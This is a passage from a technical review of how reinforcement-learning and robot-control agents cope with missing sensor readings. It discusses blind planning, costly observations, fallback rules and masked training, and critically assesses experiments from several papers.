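Akin and colleagues attribute the small drop to the RSSM, which carries the estimate forward until the next sound. But in their comparison, a version with the same recurrent core that joined the agents' inputs end to end, without attention, fell from 82.1% to 30.9%, so the way the model combined its inputs must have mattered a great deal. The results also need independent confirmation because the preprint's author details look unreliable. For example, the e-mail address listed for the first author is in another person's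 name.

### Explicit estimates against plain memory

Igl and colleagues provide the best evidence for explicit estimates, because their two agents used the same learning algorithm and faced the same missing frames. Becker and Neumann's results show that the quality of the estimate also matters, at least when the environment is noisy and images are missing for several frames. Neither result depends on giving the agent a correct model.

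Ni and colleagues' well-tuned recurrent agents performed well, which suggests that many specialised designs seemed better because they were compared with weak recurrent agents. Igl and colleagues had already improved the published recurrent agent before comparing it with DVRL, and their version beat the published agent's reported scores in most games. But in Ni and colleagues' robot tasks, some quantities were always hidden, so their result is weaker evidence about sensor dropout.

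For gaps of a few steps, an explicit estimate probably gives a modest advantage in noisy environments and little elsewhere. The case for it should be stronger in a long blackout, because a recurrent policy may never have learned to use readings that old, while a model can keep predicting. But repeated prediction compounds the model's errors, and none of these experiments compares the two kinds of agent over gaps long enough to show which effect is larger.

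## Acting without observations: planning for the blind period

An agent with a good estimate of the state still has to choose its actions. In closed-loop control, it receives a new observation before each action, whereas in open-loop control it carries out a sequence of actions without new observations. A blackout forces every agent into open-loop control, including agents trained only with working sensors.

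### Why a sighted policy makes a poor blind plan

Suppose an agent has belief b when its sensors fail, and they will return after k steps. The best blind sequence is the list of actions a₁, …, a_k that maximises

E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏV(s_k)],

where the average runs over the states in b and everything that may happen on the way, and V(s_k) is the value of the state in which the agent regains its sight. One list has to serve all the possible states at once.

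Tracking only the most likely state and taking the action a sighted policy would take there can fail, as the corridor robot from the first section shows. Each command to move right still works with probability 0.8, but the corridor now ends in a wall at cell 8, with a charger beside it. The robot starts in cell 0 and loses its sensors. With working sensors, it would move right until it reached the charger and then stop.

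After nine blind commands, the most likely position is cell 8, at 44%, so a robot that used the shortcut would stop there and miss the charger more than half the time. A robot that pushes right for 20 steps is at the wall with probability 99.998%, because the extra commands do nothing once it has arrived.

If the charger were instead behind a door at cell 8, in the middle of a long corridor, extra commands would carry the robot past the door. Its best option would be to issue nine or ten commands, and either number would leave it at the door only 30% of the time.

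The best blind plan can include moves that a sighted robot would never make. Suppose the door is at cell 5 and the wall at cell 8. If the robot heads straight for the door, its best plan is to issue six commands, which leaves it at the door 39% of the time. If it first pushes right until it is almost certainly at the wall, then commands three moves left, it ends at the door 51% of the time (assuming that moves to the left are equally reliable). The detour removes nearly all the uncertainty from the outward journey but takes many more steps.

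Route planners for vehicles can apply the same idea when sensor readings arrive intermittently. The method in *Robust belief space planning under intermittent sensing via a maximum eigenvalue-based bound* looks for the route with the least uncertainty, scoring each route by a bound on the largest eigenvalue of the error covariance. This eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where the vehicle's position is least certain.

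### Learning when to look

In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* (1996), Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein let the agent choose when to act without observing the state. Its sensors are perfect, but each use carries a penalty. Control actions change the state but provide no observations, so to learn the state the agent must take a separate sensing action, which leaves the state unchanged.

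Between observations, the agent remembers the last state it observed and the actions it has taken since, as in Chen and Liew's model of a lossy radio link. Hansen and colleagues call this record a memory state. If the agent observed state x and then took actions a and b, its memory state is xab. The agent learns the value of each action in each memory state by Q-learning, which DQN later combined with a neural network.

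The number of memory states grows exponentially with the length of the blind sequence, so Hansen and colleagues add a rule for ignoring most of them. Let g be the expected reward from taking actions a₁ to a_k blind after seeing x, and let h be the discounted value of then learning the true state for free. The agent need not explore any longer sequence that begins with these actions if

g + h ≤ V(x),

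where V(x) is the best value it has found so far from x. Free knowledge of the state is worth at least as much as any blind continuation, so if even that can't beat the best known plan, nothing further along the branch can. Hansen and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this rule still converges to an optimal policy, under the usual conditions.

They tested it on a robot in a 20-cell grid with the goal in the upper-left corner. The reward is −4 for each move, −1 for each look, and 100 for stopping at the goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.05; otherwise the robot stays in place. Allowing up to five blind moves in a row gives over 64,000 memory states, and allowing up to nine gives over 16 million. With the pruning rule and no limit on blind moves, the robot explored just under 1,000 states.

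From the bottom left-hand cell, the best plan is to move north three times and then look. All three moves succeed only 51% of the time, but an earlier look would rarely change the next move, so it isn't worth the 1 it subtracts from the total. Before stopping, a look is worthwhile unless the robot is about 99% sure that it has reached the goal, because a robot one cell away can still expect a total of about 94. As in the corridor, the edges of the grid help, because a move that would take the robot outside leaves it where it is.

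### Gaps with a known end

Sometimes the agent can't choose when to look but knows when the next reading will come, as when a remote vehicle reports its position at fixed times. A planner can then treat everything the agent does between two readings as one large action. The problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again, because the agent knows the state each time it has to choose. But the number of large actions grows exponentially with the length of the gap, and, as explained earlier, no known method avoids an exponential search in every case.

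The return of the best blind plan is at most the return with working sensors at every step, and at least the return of any particular blind plan. Both limits are easier to calculate than the best plan itself. If they are close, more searching can gain little, so the planner can stop.

For example, suppose the corridor robot has to stop at a door 8 cells away and receives its exact position every five steps. With a reading at every step, it would need 10 steps on average. If it made one move after each reading and then waited for the next, it couldn't overshoot, but it would need 50 steps on average. A faster plan that also can't overshoot is to issue as many move commands as there are cells left to the door, up to five, and then wait for the next reading. This takes about 14 steps on average, including the wait for the reading that confirms its arrival. The best possible plan therefore takes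 between 10 and 14 steps, so an exhaustive search could save at most four.

Knowing when a gap will start also helps, because the agent can do its most delicate work first. A robot that has to pass through a door and push a cart against a wall should go through the door while it can still see, then push the cart during the blackout. A drone that expects to lose its position signal can land or climb above nearby obstacles. Training a policy only with working sensors gives it no incentive to take these precautions, because it never loses sight during training.

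### Paying for a look

Nam, Fleming and Brunskill revisited costly observations with newer algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (2021). Their main example is intensive care, where a blood test gives doctors accurate information but costs money and burdens the patient. They call their model an action-contingent noiselessly observable Markov decision process. With each control action, the agent also decides whether to take an exact reading of the resulting state, which reduces its reward. If it doesn't, it receives only a symbol for "missing".

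Their first algorithm, Observe-then-Plan, has three stages:

1. The agent pays for every observation during a fixed number of episodes and records what each action led to.
2. It estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from these records.
3. It uses the estimates to plan over beliefs, including when to pay for a look.

This works because observing the state does not affect how it changes, so a model the agent learned while its sensors worked is equally valid when they drop out.

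Nam and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent reaches a return within ε of the best possible after a number of episodes of at most the order of

S⁵A²H⁵R³/ε³,

leaving out logarithmic factors, where R is the largest reward in one step and S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. In their own test, which had 720 states, eight combinations of treatments and five steps, this expression exceeds 10¹⁹ even before the division by ε³. They used 1,000 episodes of exploration instead, so the guarantee doesn't cover the experiment.

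The test used simulated patients with sepsis. The agent could start or stop antibiotics, ventilation, and a drug that raises blood pressure. It received a reward of 1 if the patient was discharged, 0 if the patient died, and 0.25 for any other step. The table gives average discounted returns after 2,000 training episodes, minus the penalty for observing.

| Method | A look costs 0.1 | A look costs 0.05 |
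|---|---|---|
| Observe-then-Plan | 0.754 | 0.740 |
| Learns its model while planning | 0.602 | 0.625 |
| DRQN, the recurrent agent described earlier | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Always looks | 0.492 | 0.638 |

A policy that kept the patient alive and in hospital for all five steps, without observing, would earn 0.693. Only Observe-then-Plan beat this. Its return was slightly lower when observing carried a smaller penalty, which can't be true of an optimal policy. The difference is within the error margins of three training runs, but it is a reason for some caution about the gaps in the table.

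For environments with continuous states, Nam and colleagues modified DVRL, the learned particle filter described in the previous section. When the agent chooses to observe, every particle moves to the observed state. When it doesn't, each particle moves to a state drawn from the learned transition model. They tested this agent on balancing a pole on a cart, where each observation reduced the reward by 0.4, and on following a mountain ridge, where each reduced it by 0.5. The agent achieved a higher final return than either ordinary DVRL or an agent that always observed, and it reached its best policy in almost half the time DVRL took.

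One step of this filter looks questionable because it counts the transition probability twice. The algorithm draws a state from the transition model, then weights the particle by that state's probability under the same model. For a normal distribution, this has the same effect as halving the variance. The filter may therefore understate the uncertainty in the agent's position after several blind steps, leading the agent to request too few observations.

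These results also come from agents that could observe whenever they needed to. Such an agent can skip observations when its next action is obvious and resume them before a difficult decision. It can't choose when a sensor fails, so success with optional observations is weak evidence of how well it would cope with losing them at such a point.

### Crossing a dark maze

In *Lights out*, Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues (2023) trained agents to act during blindness they could not avoid. The agents move through a maze in which certain cells are dark. In those cells, they receive no observation and have to act on the last one they had.

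The agent is a version of DQN with four learned parts. An encoder g turns the last observed state s into a hidden state, h₀ = g(s). An LSTM f then updates the hidden state for each action:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), a(k)).

The other two parts estimate the reward r(h) for the action just taken and the value v(h) of the position it led to. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and discounted value. The encoder makes a new hidden state whenever an observation arrives. Otherwise, the LSTM continues from the old one, so the network predicts from its own predictions, much as the world models in the previous section do.

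Training uses recorded segments of N steps. The network receives only the first state of the segment and the actions that followed. After each number of steps n up to N, its value estimate should match the one it would have made if it had seen the state at that point. The loss for one segment is

L = Σ [v(h(n)) − y(s(t+n))]² + Σ [r(h(n)) − r(t+n−1)]², summed over n = 1 to N,

where r(t+n−1) is the reward the agent actually received. The target y(s) is the best value that a slowly updated copy of the network predicts from the true state s, looking one action ahead. With N = 1, the network only learns to predict one action beyond an observation. With N = 7, it learns to chain seven predictions together.

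The target has a weakness when movement is random. It is the value for an agent that can see, so a blind agent that aims for it picks each action as if its sight would return on the next step. In the corridor example, the agent would have no reason to detour to the wall. Ordonez and colleagues describe no random movement in their mazes, where a blind agent can in principle work out exactly where it is.

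The first maze has an open room, a zigzag passage and a series of forks, and its shortest route takes 34 steps. Each part contains a dark area that takes six to eight steps to cross. Agents trained with N below 4 failed to reach the goal in time. Every agent with N from 4 to 12 reached it at some point during training, but only the one with N = 7 took close to the minimum number of steps. When Ordonez and colleagues darkened one part at a time, the agents needed an N of 3 for the best result on the forks, 4 in the room and 9 in the zigzag. In recordings, blind agents sometimes got stuck repeating their last action, which is particularly harmful in a passage that keeps changing direction.

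The second maze is one long zigzag with a shortest route of 40 steps. Ordonez and colleagues darkened the first cell of the route, then the first two, and so on, until the agent could no longer reach the goal within 150 steps. For values of N between 4 and 10, some agents still reached it when the entire route was dark. These agents had learned to predict at most ten steps ahead, and they chained their predictions to cover all 40. Letting the agents practise blind during training made no clear difference.

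This is one of the few tests of a single long blackout, but it is an easy one. The maze, the starting cell and the goal never changed, so an agent could succeed by learning a single list of 40 moves. The agent also observed its position directly, not through images or noisy readings. Each setting had only three training runs, and not all of them succeeded. Agents with N above 10 increasingly failed even when the whole maze was lit, so their results are not evidence about longer prediction. Ordonez and colleagues suggest that these agents may have needed more training, but did not test this.

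Random movement would probably change the result most. If each move failed unnoticed 1% of the time, an agent would carry out a list of 40 moves without error in 67% of attempts. With the corridor robot's failure rate of 20%, it would do so in about one of every 7,500 attempts.

### Carrying on with a stored plan

An agent can also handle a gap by making a long plan while its sensors work and following it when they don't. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated robot arms. Its policy, MGP-Long, learns by imitating demonstrations, without reward, but it faces the same problem as a reinforcement-learning agent when its observations stop.

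MGP-Long starts by planning almost the whole episode, up to 200 actions, in blocks of four. It carries out 12 actions and then takes a new observation. It uses this observation to calculate how probable each remaining block still is, discards the least probable 70% and generates replacements. If the observation is missing, it skips this revision and continues with the existing plan.

Zhuang and colleagues withheld observations at random in ten difficult tasks, such as assembling parts and pushing objects with a stick. They compared MGP-Long with two policies that planned only a few actions at a time and held still until the next observation arrived. A fourth policy planned the whole episode from the first observation alone. The table gives average success rates.

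| Policy | When an observation is missing | None withheld | Withheld with probability 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffusion Policy | Holds still | 43.5 | 20.0 |
| MGP-Short | Holds still | 48.9 | 20.5 |
| Single plan, never revised | Follows its plan | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| MGP-Long | Follows its plan | 56.3 | 52.4 |

When Zhuang and colleagues raised the probability to 0.50 and 0.70, MGP-Long still succeeded in 51% of attempts. They appear to have tested the policies that hold still at only one probability, 0.35.

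They describe this probability inconsistently, in one place as applying to each control cycle and in another as applying to each attempt as a whole. The results fit the first reading better. The 3D Diffusion Policy's success rate on the assembly task fell from 99% to 15%, but under the second reading 65% of attempts would have had no gaps, so the rate should have stayed at about 64% or higher.

If a control cycle means one round of planning, MGP-Long received about five observations in 200 steps at a probability of 0.70, and a typical gap lasted around 40 actions, or four seconds. These gaps are much longer than those in most experiments on sensor dropout. The few observations were evidently enough to recover most of the difference between never revising the plan (34%) and receiving every observation (56%).

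The comparison is less informative about holding still. Pausing the arm in a motionless scene should only delay the task, yet both policies that paused did worse than a plan carried out without any later observations. Zhuang and colleagues explain that these policies estimate movement from recent camera data, and that pauses produce static data unlike anything in their training. A version trained with pauses might do much better.

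A stored plan also depends on the scene staying the same. In five tasks where a target or obstacle moved, a plan that was never revised succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 44% for MGP-Long with all its observations. In a basketball task with a moving hoop, the success rates were 5% and 100%. Zhuang and colleagues did not test moving scenes with missing observations, so MGP-Long's success rate in that case could lie anywhere between the two rates.

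They also tested a real arm that had to put a towel in one of two baskets, depending on the colour of a light that shone briefly at the start. MGP-Long succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, and its success rate was the same when observations went missing during the movement. A diffusion policy that made one plan and used no further observations succeeded in 21. For a short task in a scene that stays still, acting almost entirely blind can work well.

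### Holding, repeating and stopping

Many controllers follow a fixed rule during a blackout instead of planning for it. They may send a zero command, repeat the last action, or bring the robot to a safe stop. The earlier control problem, in which the sensors report a deviation of 5 and then fail for ten steps, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The table gives the average squared deviation at the end of the ten steps.

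| Rule during the blackout | Stable system (a = 0.8) | Unstable system (a = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the known deviation once, then send 0 | 2.7 | 85 |
| Send 0 throughout | 3.0 | 1,043 |
| Cancel the deviation, then repeat that command | 303 | 15,700 |

Repeating the last command is by far the worst rule here, because that command was a correction and the controller applies it nine extra times. The ranking reverses when the task needs a steady effort. If a vehicle on a slope needs a constant push to stay in place, a zero command lets it roll back, while repeating the last push keeps it roughly where it was.

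An agent cannot always stop safely by holding still. A robot arm usually can, by keeping its joints where they are. But a hopper in mid-jump cannot hold still, and a zero command makes it fall. To stop safely, it has to land and settle into a stable posture, which takes several well-chosen actions, possibly without sensor readings.

Whether to stop depends on the risk of continuing and on how much reward the robot could lose. Suppose a walking robot can stand safely through a 20-step blackout but earns nothing while it does, and would lose all its remaining reward if it fell. With 900 steps left, walking on is worthwhile only if the risk of falling during the blackout is below about 2%. With 100 steps left, the limit rises to 20%.

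The robot can rarely predict how long the blackout will last, but it can continue for a few steps while its estimate is still good and then stop. In the earlier example with a = 1.2, the robot could recover from its errors after four blind steps but not after five. If it needs two steps to sit down, it has to start after the second blind step.

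## Training with sensors switched off

In masked training, a designer removes sensor readings at random while the policy learns. This prepares the policy for sensor failure in advance, whereas blind plans and stopping rules take effect only after the sensors have failed.

### The procedure

Masked training adds a few steps to an ordinary training run:

1. Draw a mask at random, to apply for one step, several steps or a whole episode.
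2. Multiply the readings by the mask, so that each missing reading becomes 0.
3. Add the mask to the policy's input as missing-data flags.
4. Let the policy act on this input, and train it as usual with PPO, SAC or another algorithm.

The reward is still computed from the simulator's true state, so it depends on what the robot actually does. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest return averaged over the masks. One network covers every combination of missing sensors, whereas training a separate policy for each combination of seven sensors, with at least one working, would require 127 policies.

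Suppose two sensors each report a deviation x exactly, and the best command is −x. The policy multiplies the two readings by weights w₁ and w₂ and sends minus the sum. If both sensors always work during training, any weights that add up to 1 are perfect, so training might equally settle on 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 5 and −4. With weights of 1 and 0, the policy does nothing if the first sensor fails. With 5 and −4, its command is five times too strong if the second fails.

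Now suppose each sensor is missing half the time in training, independently of the other. Without flags, the weights with the lowest average squared error are 2/3 and 2/3, which make the command a third too strong when both sensors work and a third too weak when only one does. With flags, the policy can learn to average the two readings when it has both and to use a single reading in full, which makes its command correct whenever at least one sensor works.

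If both sensors fail, even the best policy must send the same command whatever the value of x. Masked training can only teach the policy to make better use of the information it still receives. It can't supply information that no remaining sensor carries, so it doesn't reduce the unavoidable loss.

Sometimes an agent has to move a working sensor. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) describes a robot that had to switch from one camera to another during a real run. Its policy stopped driving the robot forward, turned it about 180 degrees to point the newly active camera at the target, and then carried on.

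### Sensor Dropout for driving

Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) proposed Sensor Dropout, an early version of masked training, in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*. Their agent drove a car around an empty track in the racing simulator TORCS. The agent had three groups of sensors: physical readings such as speed and position, a laser range finder, and a camera.

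Training used the seven combinations of sensor groups that leave at least one group working, each with equal probability. Each group was therefore available 57% of the time, and the agent never trained with every sensor off. When a group was off, the network scaled up the remaining inputs to keep the total signal at about the same strength. The camera supplied 87.9% of the inputs at this stage of the network, so when only the camera was off, the network multiplied the others by about 8.

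A policy that steers differently with each combination of sensors will jerk the wheel whenever a sensor fails or recovers. Liu and colleagues added a loss that pulls the policy's actions under every combination towards its actions under the combination with the highest estimated return. With one learning algorithm, Sensor Dropout reduced the variance of steering across combinations from 0.118 to 0.082, and the extra loss reduced it to 0.014. With another algorithm, Sensor Dropout reduced the variance from 0.333 to 0.030, and the extra loss made almost no difference.

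When some of the sensors were blocked, the policy trained without masks did badly, especially without the camera. Ordinary neural-network dropout helped somewhat. The policy trained with Sensor Dropout could still drive when both the camera and the laser were blocked. In these tests, the system had already detected the failures and rescaled the other inputs.

Liu and colleagues also report that an agent trained with Sensor Dropout lost 9.8% of its score in a noisy environment, compared with 51.7% for a baseline. The test added random noise to the sensors but removed none of them, so it provides little evidence about missing readings. The baseline also had a different design, in which a controller chose among three single-sensor policies.

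They report that the final training score was slightly lower with Sensor Dropout, but that a later test with all the sensors working showed no apparent loss. The training score may have been lower because sensors were missing during training.

### Walking and grasping with failed sensors

Peri and colleagues extended masked training to more sensors and to a real robot. Their network converts each image into a list of 512 numbers. A transformer then combines these lists as a set, so a missing image needs no placeholder. Joint readings pass through a separate small network, which receives zeros in place of missing readings and flags that mark them as missing. Training was unstable when each joint sensor fed directly into the transformer, and only one training run succeeded in their test of this design on a simulated walker.

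To draw a mask for M sensors, the training procedure picks a random number between 1 and M − 1 and selects that many sensors. It then removes each selected sensor with a fixed probability. At least one sensor always remains, and the number of missing sensors varies widely from one mask to the next.

Peri and colleagues ran the real-robot tests on the two-legged Cassie, with up to four sensors disabled. These sensors measure the angles and velocities of the shin and tarsus joints in both legs. The researchers set Cassie to walk 2.43 metres at 0.25 metres per second, which should take 9.7 seconds. The table gives the average time in seconds over two trials. The ordinary policy received zeros in place of the missing readings.

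| Failed sensors | Ordinary policy | Masked training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| One tarsus | 12–13 | 7.8–8.1 |
| One shin | Fell | 9.2–9.3 |
| Both shins | Fell | 8.7 |
| All four | Fell | 7.7 |

With masked training, Cassie stayed upright in every case, but it controlled its speed less accurately. With all four sensors disabled, it walked at about 0.32 metres per second, 27% faster than commanded. Turning was barely affected, since a full rotation took 25.1 seconds with every sensor and 25.4 seconds with all four disabled.

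These four sensors each report an angle and a velocity, so the policy lost only 8 of its 38 inputs. Peri and colleagues never removed the readings of joints that have motors. Cassie's policy also contained an LSTM, so its memory may have helped.

The tests with high-dimensional sensors used five simulated tasks for robot arms, such as stacking cubes and opening drawers. A camera on the robot and another watching the scene each supplied colour and depth images, giving four image sources. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last three columns are averages over tests with missing image sources, usually one at a time.

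| Task | Ordinary policy, all images | Masked training | Masked training with reconstruction | Same encoder, no masks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100 | 86 | 72 | 17 |
| Pick up household objects | 83 | 79 | 62 | 18 |
| Stack cubes | 96 | 82 | 72 | 15 |
| Open a drawer | 81 | 79 | 70 | 19 |
| Open a door | 76 | 77 | 65 | 28 |

The new encoder could accept any set of images, but it was of little use unless it was trained with masks. With that training, the agent kept about 92% of the ordinary policy's average success rate, and roughly 70% to 80% when only one of the four image sources remained. In the single-source case, it did better with a view of the whole scene than with the robot's own camera.

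The choice of encoder also affected the success rate. On three of the manipulation tasks, the transformer succeeded 93% more often on average than a plain network trained with masks like those used by Liu and colleagues.

Masked training took 20 hours instead of 13 for picking up a cube and 3.1 hours instead of 1 for the walker. For Cassie, training time hardly changed, at about 70 hours.

### Filling in missing values

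A designer can train a second network to predict a missing reading and pass the prediction to the policy, instead of training the policy to work without the reading. This is called imputation. A prediction based only on inputs the policy also receives adds no information, though it may make the task easier to learn. The policy also receives the prediction as a single number, with no indication of how uncertain it is.

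Peri and colleagues compared masked training with a network that predicted each missing joint reading from the previous ten time steps. On the simulated walker, the prediction network did better on average than filling in zeros, but worse than masked training. The simulated Cassie robot could not walk with zeros filled in, and it still lost a large part of its return with the prediction network.

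On Cassie, the predictions were accurate for the first five to ten steps after a failure but became much worse by steps 15 to 20. The robot then struggled to keep its balance and fell after about 250 steps. Peri and colleagues suggest that the errors compound. A slightly wrong prediction leads to a slightly wrong action, which puts the robot in a position that was rare in the training data, where the next prediction is worse.

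Giving the prediction network 50 past steps instead of ten made no significant difference, and using an LSTM only slightly delayed the large errors. Including the prediction network in the policy's training helped more, presumably because the policy could adapt to the network's errors, but returns remained below those of masked training.

The reconstruction column above shows results for another form of imputation in the arm experiments. The agent in that column also trained with masks, but had to reconstruct the missing images from its internal state. It did worse on all five tasks. Reconstruction may have been the cause, since many image details don't matter for grasping a cube. But the agent apparently also lacked the transformer encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction.

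### Traffic lights with long outages

Rodrigues and Azevedo trained a traffic-light controller for a simulated intersection on detector failures that came in bursts. The controller used a version of DQN to decide every ten seconds which lanes should get a green light. A failed detector reported an empty lane, and the controller had no flag to distinguish this from a lane that was really empty. The controller also received the time since each group of lanes last had a green light, which was a partial safeguard because it doesn't depend on any detector.

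They modelled failures with the two-state chain described earlier. In one scenario, f was 0.01 and r was 0.05, so availability was 83% and outages lasted 20 steps on average. In another, both probabilities were ten times lower, so availability stayed the same but outages lasted 200 steps on average. In a third, one input failed for two hours in the middle of a four-hour episode. They ran each scenario with failures of single-lane detectors and with failures of the combined input for all lanes that get a green light together.

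A controller trained without sensor failures was very unreliable when sensors failed. Training with failures made it more robust, but the result also depended on neural-network dropout (switching off random units). The table gives average travel times in seconds for controllers trained with failures.

| Outage length | What fails | No network dropout | With network dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps on average | Single lanes | 315 | 222 |
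| 20 steps on average | Whole groups | 355 | 286 |
| 200 steps on average | Single lanes | 259 | 233 |
| 200 steps on average | Whole groups | 437 | 281 |
| Two hours | One lane | 223 | 215 |
| Two hours | One group | 241 | 234 |

With no failures, the average was 202 seconds. A conventional controller that responds to arriving cars took 300 seconds with working detectors. Rodrigues and Azevedo conclude that their method significantly outperforms this controller even with faulty detectors. With network dropout, the learned controller did much better than the conventional one when single lanes failed, but only about 5% to 6% better when whole groups failed. Without network dropout, it sometimes did worse.

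The traffic-control researchers suggest that network dropout stops the network from depending on particular combinations of inputs. Peri and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they used it instead of masked training. On the walker, switching off 20% of units made the policy somewhat more robust, but at 50% it struggled to learn. The two results are compatible because the traffic controllers were trained with failures as well as network dropout. Network dropout therefore seems to be a useful supplement to masked training but a poor substitute for it.

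With network dropout, outages ten times as long hardly changed the travel time. One reason may be that the controller could keep traffic moving with the other detectors and the green-light timers, so it did not have to remember anything. The averages are much weaker evidence of how it handles a loss of all detectors, because such a loss is rare. If the four groups fail independently, all are down at one step in about 1,300. In the scenario with 200-step outages, such a loss would last about 50 steps but occur only once in roughly 45 episodes.

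### Hiding everything

None of the masks so far regularly removes every reading. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, did this on purpose to see whether an agent would learn to predict its environment without being trained to. At each step, the agent sees the real observation with probability p. Otherwise, a second network generates a substitute from the previous observation, real or generated, and the last action:

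o(t) = the real observation with probability p, or M(o(t−1), a(t−1)) with probability 1 − p.

In what Freeman and colleagues call observational dropout, the policy sometimes receives a prediction from a second network, M, in place of the real observation, and it isn't told which it has received. Both networks are trained only for reward, with no separate penalty when M predicts wrongly.

In one test, an agent had to move a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The agent still solved the task when it saw only 10% of observations, and at 5% it succeeded about half the time. In a car-racing game, the agent could still drive with 70% of the frames removed.

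To check what the model M had learned, the researchers trained new policies entirely inside it and then moved them to the real cart. Some could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. Policies succeeded more often when M came from an agent that had seen few observations. Agents that saw most observations didn't need a model and never learned one.

The model M learned only as much as the task required. It captured the difficult upward swing better than the balancing, where an occasional real observation was enough to correct the policy. In the racing game, it predicted small movements and upcoming bends, but after many frames without a real image it could generate a bend that wasn't there, an error that the next real frame corrected.

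Training of this kind includes blackouts. At p = 0.1, about 12 gaps of 20 steps or more begin in every 1,000 steps. At p = 0.3, as in the racing result, a gap that long begins only about once in 4,000 steps. However, the scores average performance over gaps of all lengths, so they don't show how well the agents performed in the longest ones.

### Training against the worst missing reading

Uniformly random masks give every sensor the same amount of practice, although losing some sensors does far more harm than losing others. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, imagine an adversary that knows the policy and removes whichever readings will hurt it most. They call this adversarial missingness. The aim is to find the policy π that achieves

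max over π of min over u of V(π, u),

where u is a set of at most k missing readings and V(π, u) is the expected return without them. In their experiments, k is 1, and the chosen reading stays missing for the whole episode. The agent keeps all its other readings, so even the worst case here is not a blackout.

They train the agent with SAC, zeros and flags, and remove one reading in each episode. Every 5,000 steps, they test the policy without each reading in turn and record the average return aᵢ. The probability of removing reading i in later episodes is then proportional to

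1 / (aᵢ − l + ε),

where l is a lower bound on the return, set to 0, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, if the returns without three readings are 3,000, 1,000 and 100, the agent trains without them in 3%, 9% and 88% of episodes. The choice remains random because always removing the most harmful reading could make training unstable and cause the agent to forget how to handle the others.

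Stahlhofen and colleagues compared this rule with uniform masks on the simulated hopper, walker and ant, averaging five training runs for each. They measured the worst-case return, which is the return after removing the reading whose loss lowers it most. Their rule gave a higher worst-case return on all three robots, and the advantage grew with the number of readings, from 11 on the hopper to 17 on the walker and 105 on the ant. On the ant, the agent trained with uniform masks had a very low worst-case return.

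Uniform masks may have failed there because they gave the ant so little practice without each reading. In 1,000 episodes, the ant trains without a given reading about ten times, compared with 91 times for the hopper. Average return can easily hide the resulting weakness. If an ant earned 4,000 when any one of 104 readings was missing but nothing when the remaining one was, its average return would fall by only 1%.

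The rule switches off a reading more often when the agent's return without it is low, even if practice can't raise that return. If no other sensor can replace the reading, the agent may spend most of its training on a loss it can't reduce. And if the return without one reading falls to 0, the formula gives that reading a weight of 1/ε, or 100 million, so the agent trains without it in practically every episode until the next update, which is the concentration on one reading that the random choice was meant to avoid.

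The tests also require a lot of computation. Removing each of the ant's 105 readings in turn and running one full 1,000-step episode each time takes 105,000 steps, 21 times as many as the agent trains for between updates. Stahlhofen and colleagues leave less demanding tests and the loss of several readings at once to later work. They report only worst-case returns, so the rule's effect on returns when every sensor works is unknown.

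### Choosing which failures to train on

A policy trained only on complete data can perform worse when sensor data is missing than a policy that never had the sensor. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) tested robot-arm policies that learned by imitation from colour and depth images. Depth cameras leave holes in their images where they can't measure a distance. When policies trained on complete depth images were given images with holes at a real camera's rate, two of the three types did worse than colour-only policies, by 14 and 27 percentage points. In 26 tests of policies trained with holes and given complete images, no success rate changed by more than 4.1 points.

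The rate of missing readings in training may also matter. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. In each episode, they removed a random share of its 114 magnetic sensors without flagging which were missing. They then tested the agents in simulation without the 33 sensors that were actually broken in the DIII-D tokamak.

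An agent trained with 10% of sensors missing had an average shape error of 5.4 centimetres. The average was 4.1 centimetres for training with 30% missing and 3.9 for 50%, but the agent trained at 50% lost control of the plasma's shape for some targets. An agent trained on the exact pattern of missing sensors averaged 3.4 centimetres. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that a training rate of 30% works best because it matches the real rate of missing sensors.

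This conclusion rests on one training run for each rate, and another result in the paper casts doubt on it. The paper describes the agents in a separate set of tests as trained without any masking. The complete agent in that set had an error of 4.0 centimetres on the same broken sensors, slightly lower than the error of the agent trained at the 30% rate.

Their masks also cover a narrow range of failures. If each of 114 sensors is missing with probability 0.3, the number missing is nearly always between 24 and 44, so the agent almost never trains with 10 missing or with none. At a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, it would almost never train with 33 missing. Peri and colleagues cover the whole range by first choosing the number of missing sensors at random.

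How long an outage lasts matters less if the remaining sensors provide enough information. A memoryless policy receives the same kind of input on the first step of a failure as on the thousandth. Peri and colleagues drew new masks for each batch of training data, yet their policies coped with failures that lasted an entire trial. A long failure can still cause trouble if it gradually takes the robot into positions it never reached in training.

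The length of a gap in sensor readings matters much more when the agent has to rely on memory. An agent trained on one-step gaps can do well by reusing the last reading, but in a long gap that reading becomes as misleading as one from a frozen sensor. Noronha and Liang criticise earlier work for ignoring failures that persist over time, although their own experiments also removed observations independently at each step.

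Training an agent on the same outage lengths it will face in use doesn't always help. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* compared three sets of 300 training trajectories. The set with the same outage lengths as the tests, from 4 to 34 steps, had no consistent advantage.

There is little evidence on how well training transfers to blackouts longer than any the agent has experienced. Rodrigues and Azevedo trained and tested on the same kinds of failure, so their results don't measure this. Ordonez and colleagues' agents crossed 40 dark cells in a maze after learning to predict at most ten steps ahead, but the maze never changed.

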